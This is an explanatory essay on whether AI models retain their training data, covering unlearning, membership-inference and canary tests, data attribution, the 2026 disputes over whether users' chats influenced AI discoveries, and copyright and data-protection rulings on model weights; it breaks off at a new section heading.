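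Removing records from a model's training data does not prevent it from producing similar outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can still draw Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character. A model could also infer a person's likely health problems from other patients' records and a few details in a question, even if its developer had removed that person's own records.

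If a system has written down an inference about someone's health, an engineer can delete the note. But the ability to make the same inference again comes from patterns across many people's data, so there is no single record to remove, and the developer can only try to block the answer.

Blocking answers leaves the training data's influence in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law that demands removal. It can also require the company to retain some of the secret information. A filter that stops the assistant from revealing Alder's bid has to recognize the bid, so it must contain the names and perhaps the price.

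Bogen and colleagues conclude that courts and regulators should decide which aim matters in each case and ask for reasonable best efforts, because perfect results are unlikely. Some regulators have gone further and sought the destruction of whole models. A critic could say that the argument demands too much, since an answer wrongs nobody if a model retrained only on permitted data would also give it. That is a fair point about removal, because the bank has not breached Alder's confidence if the model can estimate $42 from Birch's published accounts. But Alder would still want the assistant to withhold the figure, and removing the memo from training would not ensure that.

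### Deleting a file from a store

An engineer can delete the memo from a document store without retraining anything, and anyone with permission to search the store can check that the file is gone.

Abdullah X points out that removing records from training data does not erase them from backups, caches or saved copies of the model. Ordinary document stores have backups and caches too. Material derived from the memo can be harder to find. The assistant may have summarized the memo for a weekly report, quoted it in a draft email, or saved the price to a banker's memory file. A search for "Alder" will find most of these, but it will miss a note about "the hearing-aid deal, low forties".

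The bank would face the same search if it had trained a model on its files, because it can't retrain without the memo until it has found every copy in the training data. But deleting a copy from a store takes moments, even if the copy turns up a month later, whereas finding one late in the training data can mean retraining the model again.

A bank that uses protected data both in training and at run time has to remove it from both the model and the searchable store. Bogen and colleagues warn that a model can use information it has unlearned once someone puts that information back into its context. If the bank retrains its model without the memo but leaves one summary of it in the store, a trader's next question could retrieve the $42.

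## Proving or disproving that data influenced a model

Suppose a trader at the bank asks its model about likely takeovers and then buys Birch shares a week before the bid. Alder's lawyers want to know whether the model had trained on the memo. They can question the model but can't see its training data, and an extraction test may recover nothing even if that data included the memo.

### Comparing losses

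Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss on a memo suggests that the model trained on it. But any good model would have a low loss on a memo full of stock phrases, so the tester needs to know what the loss on this memo would have been without training on it.

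The strongest tests estimate this by training more models. The tester builds many "reference models" of the same design on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of them train on the memo. Suppose the average loss per token is about 2.1 in the models that trained on it and 2.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the loss in the suspect model is 2.0, the tester calculates

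Λ = P(loss of 2.0 | memo in training) / P(loss of 2.0 | memo not in training)

If the distributions are bell-shaped, Λ is about 6.5. A lawyer who started with even odds should now be about 87% sure that the model trained on the memo, but one who started at 1% should be only about 6% sure.

In practice the two groups overlap much more than this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random training record as more likely to be training data than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When models were trained with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, as is common in large training runs,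 the best AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553.

More passes over the training data made records easier to detect. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Records used late in training were also easier to detect. Both findings suggest that the test would work better on a bank's fine-tuned model than on a general one, though the study did not test fine-tuning.

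The test was often wrong even about the records it rated most likely to be training data. Of the top 1,000, 713 were training records. Guessing would have got about 500 right, because half of all the candidates were training records. If only one candidate in 100 had been a training record, only about 2.4% of the records rated this highly would have been training data.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 records that the test had correctly identified. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So when Alder's lawyers fail to extract the memo, they learn little about whether the model trained on it.

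Outsiders can't train a hundred copies of a leading commercial model, so they have to use tests that need no reference models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried such tests on models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most barely beat guessing. They attributed this to large datasets, few passes over the data, and the phrases that training texts often share with new ones.

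### The missing comparison set

Some earlier studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. A test can do well on such a comparison by picking up differences in dates and topics, without detecting whether the model was trained on the texts. Duan and colleagues traced the apparent successes they examined to such differences.

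Alder's lawyers could make the same mistake. If they compare the memo with deal memos from the following year, the later memos will mention newer companies and different interest rates, which may raise the model's loss on them even if it trained on none of the memos. Without closely matched memos that the model never saw, like the 999 in the earlier example, the lawyers can't know how often the test would give a false positive. A mathematician with a single unpublished proof has no such matched texts to compare it with.

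Testing many documents together gives a stronger signal. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models only when it combines weak evidence from individual paragraphs to judge whether a whole document or collection was in the training data.

Suppose training on a document lowers its loss by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.6. That difference is nearly useless for telling whether one document was used in training. Averaging over 100 independent documents cuts the random variation to a tenth, so the same difference equals 3.6 standard deviations of the average. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 5,000 tests.

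However, averaging removes only random variation. If the 100 documents were slightly more predictable than the comparison documents to begin with, the test would show the same gap for a developer that had never used them. A larger collection makes a bad comparison set more misleading, because the result looks more certain.

### Planting random strings

The owner of a document can create a sound comparison set in advance. Before the bank sends its files to an outside vendor, it generates 1,000 random strings of the same length. It picks one at random, writes it into the files, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the vendor releases its next model, the bank measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the vendor never trained on the files, the planted string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so

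P(planted string ranks k-th or better by chance) = k / 1,000

A first place would happen by chance once in 1,000 times. Because the bank made the random draw itself, this probability holds no matter how the vendor's model behaves. The exposure measure uses the same kind of ranking, but here the ranking is evidence about somebody else's model.

The bank should deposit the list and its choice with a third party before the test, or a critic could say that it picked the winning string afterwards. It should also turn off search and memory during the test, or the string could come from the context. If 50 customers run the same test on an innocent vendor, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will see its string rank first by luck, so customers should publish their failures too. The bank also needs the probability that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services do not reveal.

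Failure to detect the string is only weak evidence that the vendor didn't train on the bank's files. Text that appears only once seldom leaves a recoverable trace, so the bank would have to repeat the string in many files, and even then the vendor's cleaning software might delete it as junk. The vendor could also use the files without teaching the model their wording, for example by turning customers' problems into exercises for reinforcement learning or having another model rewrite the files. The model could then learn the ideas in the files without learning the string.

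Planted strings could also test an opt-out. A customer could put one string in an account that allows training and a different one in an account that forbids it. If the model later ranked only the first string highly, that would be some evidence that the provider respects the setting. If it ranked neither highly, the customer would learn almost nothing.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

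Even if Alder's lawyers prove that the model trained on the memo, they may still have to show that the memo affected what the trader saw. Data attribution is an attempt to estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. The direct way is to train the model again without the memo and see whether the answer changes. Because training involves chance, the bank would need several runs with the memo and several without it. That might be affordable for fine-tuning, but not for training a general model.

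A cheaper estimate comes from the training step described at the start. When a model trains on record z, its weights change by −η∇L(z). If the step is small, the loss on some other text q, such as the answer "Alder will bid $42", changes by about

ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of rates entry by entry and adding the products. If the total is positive, training on z lowers the loss on q and makes that answer more probable. The record's score is the sum of the changes over every step that used z.

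A developer with the training data and saved copies of the model can use such scores to list the records that may have influenced it. But the calculation needs a number for every weight and every record, so at the scale of a leading model the developer has to compress the numbers or search only part of the data. The formula also ignores how an early change to the weights alters all the later training steps.

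If a technique appears in both a published paper and a private conversation, removing either one may leave the model's answer unchanged, while removing both may change it completely. In that case, attribution can't identify which of them the model learned from. This matters in the disputes that followed several AI discoveries in 2026, because much of the contested knowledge was also public.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

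On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem is whether equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed growing without limit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions and had put their drafts into sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

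The dates in this table come from OpenAI, Willison, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 9 | Start of the two months of prompts that OpenAI later ruled out as an influence |
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
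| August 22 | They have a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that somebody has solved two of the prize problems, and sets its model to work on those still open |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof and contacts the pair |
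| September 7 | Buckmaster publishes their results and his account of the affair |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |
| September 9 | OpenAI gives the New York Times a stronger denial |

When first asked about the Codex sessions, OpenAI denied having accessed them directly but did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models. In its announcement, OpenAI also wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem.

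A day later the company went further, calling it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, explicitly including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine. That period covers the August breakthrough and the computer-checked proof, the most valuable things the sessions could have contained.

But the pair had worked together for most of a year, so the denial leaves out months of earlier prompts. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. OpenAI's two statements are consistent if any influence came from older data. The company may have stopped collecting user data for this model before July 9, which would make later influence impossible, but it didn't give that as a reason. The training start date can't be the reason, because OpenAI was still training the model during the effort and moved its agents to a newer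 version partway through.

The similarity between the two projects is weak evidence of influence. Both teams proved results for fluids acted on by a smooth outside force, an approach few mathematicians were pursuing. But Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, much of it already published, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also had separate groups of agents try every official version of the problem. For the Euler equations, its agents proved a result without an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge proved one with an outside force. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after seeing the pair's work that the approaches appeared different.

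The proofs differ, so it is unlikely that the drafts supplied the argument. The difference is weaker evidence against a subtler influence. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the way to the Navier–Stokes proof, and if the drafts made them slightly more inclined to try one approach, that could have mattered early on without leaving any sign in the result.

Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI recognized the pair as the first to prove the Euler result with an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

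### What a rumor can do

Nobody disputes that news of the pair's work helped prompt OpenAI's effort. News is a third way for information to spread, besides training and run-time access, and it can do so without any of the pair's text reaching a model. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw may be enough for someone to search for it with AI agents.

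The rumor did not have to be accurate to have an effect. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though they believed they had a proof for an easier version. OpenAI learned only that such problems might now be within reach, and that was enough for it to start an effort that cost millions of dollars. It then concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its own agents had made progress on the Euler equations.

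The same could happen with the Alder bid. A trader who hears that somebody is about to bid for Birch can buy shares without knowing the offer price. A banker could reveal the planned bid over lunch even if the bank never trained a model on the memo.

### One answer to two questions

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, asked OpenAI similar questions a month before Buckmaster did. At the start of August, OpenAI had released ten mathematical results, including the first example of a "non-sofic" group (roughly, an algebraic structure that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate). A crucial step used work that Thom and Gábor Kun had published in 2019. Thom (2026) explains in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he and a colleague had also discussed these techniques and possible extensions at length with ChatGPT in the preceding months.

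Thom asked whether his ChatGPT conversations were in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom did not pursue the matter then, since the techniques were public and their use proved nothing about his chats. He returned to it when OpenAI, in its Navier–Stokes announcement, denied direct access but left open the possibility of indirect influence through training. He could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both possibilities or only direct access, and he called the answer "materially misleading".

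Thom had turned off training in his account on June 29, about a month before the result appeared. The setting applied only to later conversations, so his earlier chats could still have entered a training set. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that opting out does not remove earlier chats that were eligible for training. Thom adds that users cannot check whether OpenAI respects the setting.

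He was suspicious mainly because the model had used an unexpected approach. Most specialists had thought others more promising, including one based on quantum games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematicians had already worked hard on the popular approaches, so a successful proof was fairly likely to come from a neglected one. The model could also have learned Thom's techniques from his papers.

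Thom has not claimed to have proof. He wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the relevant privacy settings, datasets and saved versions of the model, and to explain what it means by de-identified data derived from usage. As of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

### The Copenhagen enzymes

Anthropic faced a similar complaint from biologists. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria, and its repeats resemble CRISPR, a repeating pattern in the DNA of certain bacteria that is the basis of modern gene editing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports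 that Anthropic used about 950 Claude agents and that a Copenhagen biologist's team had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

The biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. In October, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

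Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Unlike Sellke's answer to Thom, this reply covers both training and access. But if the claim about training applies to Claude in general, it seems to conflict with Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow the company to train on chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic may have meant only the Copenhagen team's transcripts, or only transcripts from their type of account.

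Neither part of the reply addresses Mestre's explanation. A scientist who had heard about the enzymes from colleagues could have pointed the agents toward them without opening any transcripts. Coincidence is also plausible, because Claude's agents were searching DNA databases where anyone could have found the pattern.

### What would have settled each case

For Buckmaster, the most useful evidence would be dated records of the user data in each stage of training, including when OpenAI stopped collecting it and which settings applied to both men's accounts. Complete records could prove that the sessions had no influence through training by showing that the drafts never entered it. No test of the finished model can prove this.

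Even if some of the data had lost its user names, OpenAI could, with the pair's permission, search it for unusual formulas and phrases from the drafts. A match would show that the drafts had entered training. The search would miss material that another model had rewritten, so finding no match would be weaker evidence that the drafts had not entered training.

To test whether the drafts mattered, OpenAI could retrain the model without them, at least from the point where they entered, and repeat the search for a proof several times. If the retrained model took the same route about as often as the original did, the drafts probably didn't matter. Each attempt would cost millions of dollars. Now that both sides have published, mathematicians can run a much cheaper test. They can look for a mistake or an arbitrary choice of constant that OpenAI's proof shares with the pair's drafts and with no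 earlier paper, since one good example would be hard to explain as coincidence.

In Thom's case, training and access are separate questions. A log of everything the agents could read would show whether they had access to his chats. On training, OpenAI would have to show whether it had selected any of his conversations from before June 29 for training. Even then, because the chats overlap with his published papers, only unpublished extensions could show that the model had learned from the chats in particular. If Thom had planted one random string in his chats before June 29 and another afterwards, he might have been able to test both OpenAI's denial and its opt-out.

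The instructions Anthropic's scientists gave the agents are probably the most revealing documents in the Copenhagen case. If the scientists asked only for unusual patterns near unknown genes, Mestre's explanation becomes much less likely. But if they named the family of enzymes his team had been studying, Anthropic would have to explain why they chose it.

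## What copyright and data protection law say a model contains

Even if Alder's lawyers proved that a model had trained on the memo, they would still need to show that the training broke a law. Copyright law restricts copying a work, and European data protection law restricts "processing" information about people, which includes storing it. In both fields, much depends on what the weights contain. If they contain a copy of a novel or a patient's diagnosis, a company that downloads, stores or runs the model may need permission to do so, even long after training ended. Otherwise, the law can treat training and run-time use separately, and a developer's breach in training need not affect anyone who uses the finished model.

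Neither copyright nor data protection law protects the $42 bid. Copyright covers the memo's wording but not its facts, and data protection law covers the executives the memo names but not their companies' plans, so a model that paraphrased the bid would probably violate neither. But these are the areas of law in which courts and regulators have had to decide what a model's weights contain.

### The Munich and London rulings

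In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contained copies of works used to train it, and reached opposite conclusions.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The judges read "reproduction" broadly, in line with EU directives, and thought it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics as probability values rather than as plain text. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found reproduction both in the model and in its answers to users.

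Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the memorized tokens' probabilities were "often close to 100%", so the court was dealing with text that the model readily reproduced. For example, if every token in a 50-token passage had a probability of 0.99, the model would produce the whole passage in about 61% of attempts.

OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them automatically. The court accepted that this covered copying the lyrics to prepare the training data, but not training itself, reasoning that lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. On this reasoning, a company that runs such a model in a German data center holds a copy of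 the lyrics even if no user ever asks for them.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court mistook incidental memorization for copying and undermined the purpose of the mining exception. The first objection is weak, because people can infringe copyright without meaning to. The second is stronger. A developer can't know for certain which texts a model will memorize until after training, so under the court's reasoning the developer may learn only then whether the exception applied.

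Complying is also difficult. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court recognized that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licenses and retraining for later versions. A filter would stop the lyrics from reaching users but leave them in the weights, where the court had also found a copy. The ruling was not final when the firm described it. OpenAI had announced an appeal, and the higher court in Munich could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

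The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, Getty admitted there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an article that is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

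Getty built its case on that last rule. According to *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025), it argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have involved infringement. It did not try to show that they contained any of its photographs. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a set of weights, but rejected Getty's argument because an infringing copy has to be a copy. *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* (Mondaq) quotes her conclusion that it was "not enough" for Stability to have made copies while making the model. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's works.

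Much of the disagreement comes from the different evidence in the two cases. GEMA had evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics, while Getty argued that it didn't need to show that the weights contained its pictures. Researchers had already recovered a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from Stable Diffusion, the model in the Getty case, so it can memorize some images. An English judge with proof of that kind might well find that a model contains a copy, since the Getty ruling doesn't exclude intangible copies. The ruling is therefore not a general finding that models never contain training data.

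Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it thought the point could have "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's argument succeeds, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if nobody can recover a picture from it.

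Even then, the result might depend on where the model runs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that users in the UK download the weights for one version of Stable Diffusion but reach the other through servers abroad. Only the downloaded weights enter the country, so Stability could perhaps avoid liability by offering just the online version. For the same reason, a London bank would be better protected if it sent its requests to a model in Virginia than if it installed the model on its own computers.

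Hosting a model abroad may not shield its developer from liability if the model's answers reproduce protected text. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Advisers' opinions do not bind the court, and a court can find a developer liable for a model's answers without deciding whether the weights are a copy.

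### How US courts separate acquisition, training and output

US courts have mostly asked whether copying was "fair use", a defense that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A developer may copy a book at several stages: when it acquires the book, when it prepares and trains on the text, and perhaps when the model outputs part of the text. Judges have considered these stages separately.

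In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The judge assumed that the models kept compressed copies of the books, and still ruled for Anthropic on training. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and he noted that they would have had a different case if it had.

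In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district reached the same result on training, but cautioned that the authors had lost because they brought too little evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books. Other authors might win by proving lost sales, without showing that the weights contain a sentence of their work.

The most important federal appeals court ruling so far, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), concerns a much simpler system. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant".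 The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross then trained its system on the memos to identify which passages answered which questions.

Ross's trained system returned only passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and a user could not have made it output a headnote. But the appeals court held on September 29, 2026 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only to train a system and did not republish them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges saw training as an intermediate step toward a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

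The trial judge had found copying without examining the model. In an earlier part of the case, described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developer's use of copyrighted material to train AI*, he compared the training memos with the headnotes and the opinions. If a memo question looked more like the headnote than the opinion, he treated that as strong evidence of copying. On this basis, he found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

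The Third Circuit described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing new. Ross had also advertised itself as a direct competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it. A chatbot that writes essays on every subject is much harder to describe as a substitute for one book. But lawyers expect litigants to start testing the court's reasoning almost immediately in cases about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

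The ruling would be most useful to a company like the manufacturer whose AI vendor trained on its manuals. If the vendor used them to build a competing troubleshooting guide, the manufacturer could argue that the copying was unfair even if the guide never quoted the manuals. The argument would be weaker for the failure records, because copyright doesn't protect bare facts.

### Counting a model as a copy

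No US court has decided whether a model is itself a copy of a work it has memorized. Authors in two early cases argued that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, because its developer trained it on their works, but the courts rejected that claim. More than a hundred AI copyright cases are pending, so a ruling may come soon. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a developer whose model memorized one novel could lose the whole model, including everything else it has learned.

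US law defines a copy as an object in which someone has fixed a work, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. This definition is harder to apply to a model that produces a passage in one attempt and something else in the next than to a book or a disk. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper predict that courts applying current law will probably take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley formerly represented AI developers in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though as of July 2026 he was not working for any clients.

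A model contains a copy of a song's lyrics if it gives most of them when asked, but it does not contain a copy of a page of a novel if it needs 10²¹ attempts to produce that page. Cases between these two are harder to decide.

If a model produces a 50-token passage once in 1,000 attempts, a 99% chance of extracting it requires about 4,600 attempts. That is about 230,000 tokens of output, which would cost $2.30 at $10 per million tokens. Because extraction is cheap and a short program can do it, a judge could reasonably call it straightforward.

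A defendant could reply that normally only someone who already has the work can supply the preceding text and recognize the right continuation. Fifty tokens may also be too little to infringe the copyright in a long book. Producing one passage also doesn't show that the model can produce the rest. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each of the 40 passages in a 2,000-token memo when continuing from the passage before it, its chance of producing the whole memo in one attempt would be 10⁻¹²⁰.

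If the model instead produces the *whole* memo once in 1,000 attempts, the typical probability of each token must be about 0.997. By the Munich court's reasoning, the memo would seem to be stored in the weights, yet an ordinary user would almost never see it. The functional test could go either way, depending on whether a judge considers one attempt by an ordinary user or a few thousand by someone determined.

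This model probably contains a copy. Recovering a file from a damaged disk may also take many attempts, but the file is still on the disk. The case is much weaker for a single 50-token passage, because some text at that level may be merely predictable. A judge would need a comparison with unseen text to distinguish memorization from accurate prediction.

Counting one person's attempts can also be misleading for a popular service. If 100,000 people typed the same opening in a day, about 100 of them would receive the passage. Each of those answers could infringe copyright, whatever a court decided about the weights.

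Judges would also have to decide whether to test the chatbot or the model's weights. A provider's filters and other safeguards can hide memorized text without removing it from the weights, as the experiments with novels showed. If a court tested only the filtered chatbot, the provider might legally hold no copy, while someone who obtained the same weights without the filter would hold one. Testing the weights directly would avoid this inconsistency, but few claimants could do so without a court order.

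### Whether weights hold personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It generally gives people the right to see data about them, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have the data erased. If a model's weights hold personal data, those rights could apply to the model, and anyone who stored it would need a legal basis.

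Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Software breaks a name into tokens, and training records statistical relationships among tokens rather than entries about people. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model's weights. Training on personal data must still be lawful, but a company does not break the law merely by using a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

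The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024, issued that December at the request of the Irish regulator. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant;
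- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the user intends it, is also insignificant.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer selected its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks, including extraction and membership inference.

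Hamburg's description of tokens is accurate, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A compressed file may not contain a readable name either, yet it still holds the name if ordinary software can restore it. Wang and Asokan recovered Enron email addresses from a model, and it is hard to argue that this model held no information about the people concerned, even if some of the addresses were guessable. Hamburg's view fits better when a person is mentioned once in trillions of tokens and nobody can recover their details. The Board's test can accommodate both cases, but it requires developers to run and document a great many tests.

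The choice between these views affects organizations that took no part in the training. Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on patients' records and a hospital then installs it. If the model is anonymous by the Board's standard, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect the hospital's use. If the model still holds the patients' data, the hospital should have checked appropriately how the developer obtained that data, and regulators may take the original breach into account. In either case, the GDPR applies to any new patient records the hospital enters.

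In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health information, if they found it in their training data or models. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The proposal assumes that a model can contain personal data, contrary to Hamburg's position. It would also accept hiding the data instead of removing it where unlearning is hardest.

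### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Canadian regulators looked at what a company does with information, from its collection to the answers the company's product gives. The federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began investigating OpenAI together in 2023 and published their findings on May 6, 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory. Their questions included whether OpenAI had valid consent, kept information no longer than it should, and let people see and correct what it held about them.

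OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no staff or offices in the country. The regulators replied that OpenAI had developed the system partly with Canadians' personal information, and that this work was "inextricably connected to the commercial activity of deploying this service". They also noted that OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still using them to train models. The regulators therefore did not separate training from use when deciding whether the law applied.

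The regulators counted the personal information of ChatGPT's Canadian users, as well as information from Canadian sources, among the material that OpenAI had used to develop and run the service. OpenAI argued that privacy law did not cover answers that people generated for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators rejected this argument because the exemption for such purposes protects individuals, not a company that sells the service.

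Quebec's regulator added that OpenAI still held and used personal information about people in Quebec to support the functioning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That could refer to the stored datasets, the weights or both. The regulator had authority in either case because OpenAI held the datasets.

After receiving preliminary findings and recommendations, OpenAI maintained that it already complied with the law in most respects. It also described new protective measures, but it had applied them only to later models. They did not change the models the regulators had investigated, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had already been trained on people's information.

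### Which rules depend on extraction

Some of these rules require evidence that training material is recoverable from a model, and others apply even if nobody can recover anything.

| Rule or position | What mainly decides the result | Does extraction evidence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich court, *GEMA* | Whether the model can reproduce the work | Yes |
| English High Court, *Getty* | Whether the weights are or contain a copy | Yes, as a way of proving it |
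| Getty's argument on appeal | Whether making the weights in the UK would have infringed | No |
| US rulings on training, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* | The purpose of the copying and its effect on the market | Only in part |
| US ruling on pirated books, *Bartz* | How the developer obtained and kept them | No |
| Third Circuit, *Ross* | Whether the copying served a competing product | No |
| Lemley and Cooper's functional test | How easily someone can extract the work | Yes |
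| European Data Protection Board | How likely anyone is to obtain personal data from the model | Yes |
| Hamburg regulator | The form in which a model stores information | No, for the weights |
| Canadian regulators' authority over training | Whether the company collected and used Canadians' information | No |

If a developer trained a large general model on the Alder memo only once, most of the rules that depend on extraction would probably treat the weights as containing no copy of it. The bank could still complain that the developer had copied the memo into a training set, and an executive named in the memo could object to the collection of personal data. Both would need records of what the developer collected, which they could not replace by querying the finished model.

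## Whether promises not to train on confidential data can be enforced

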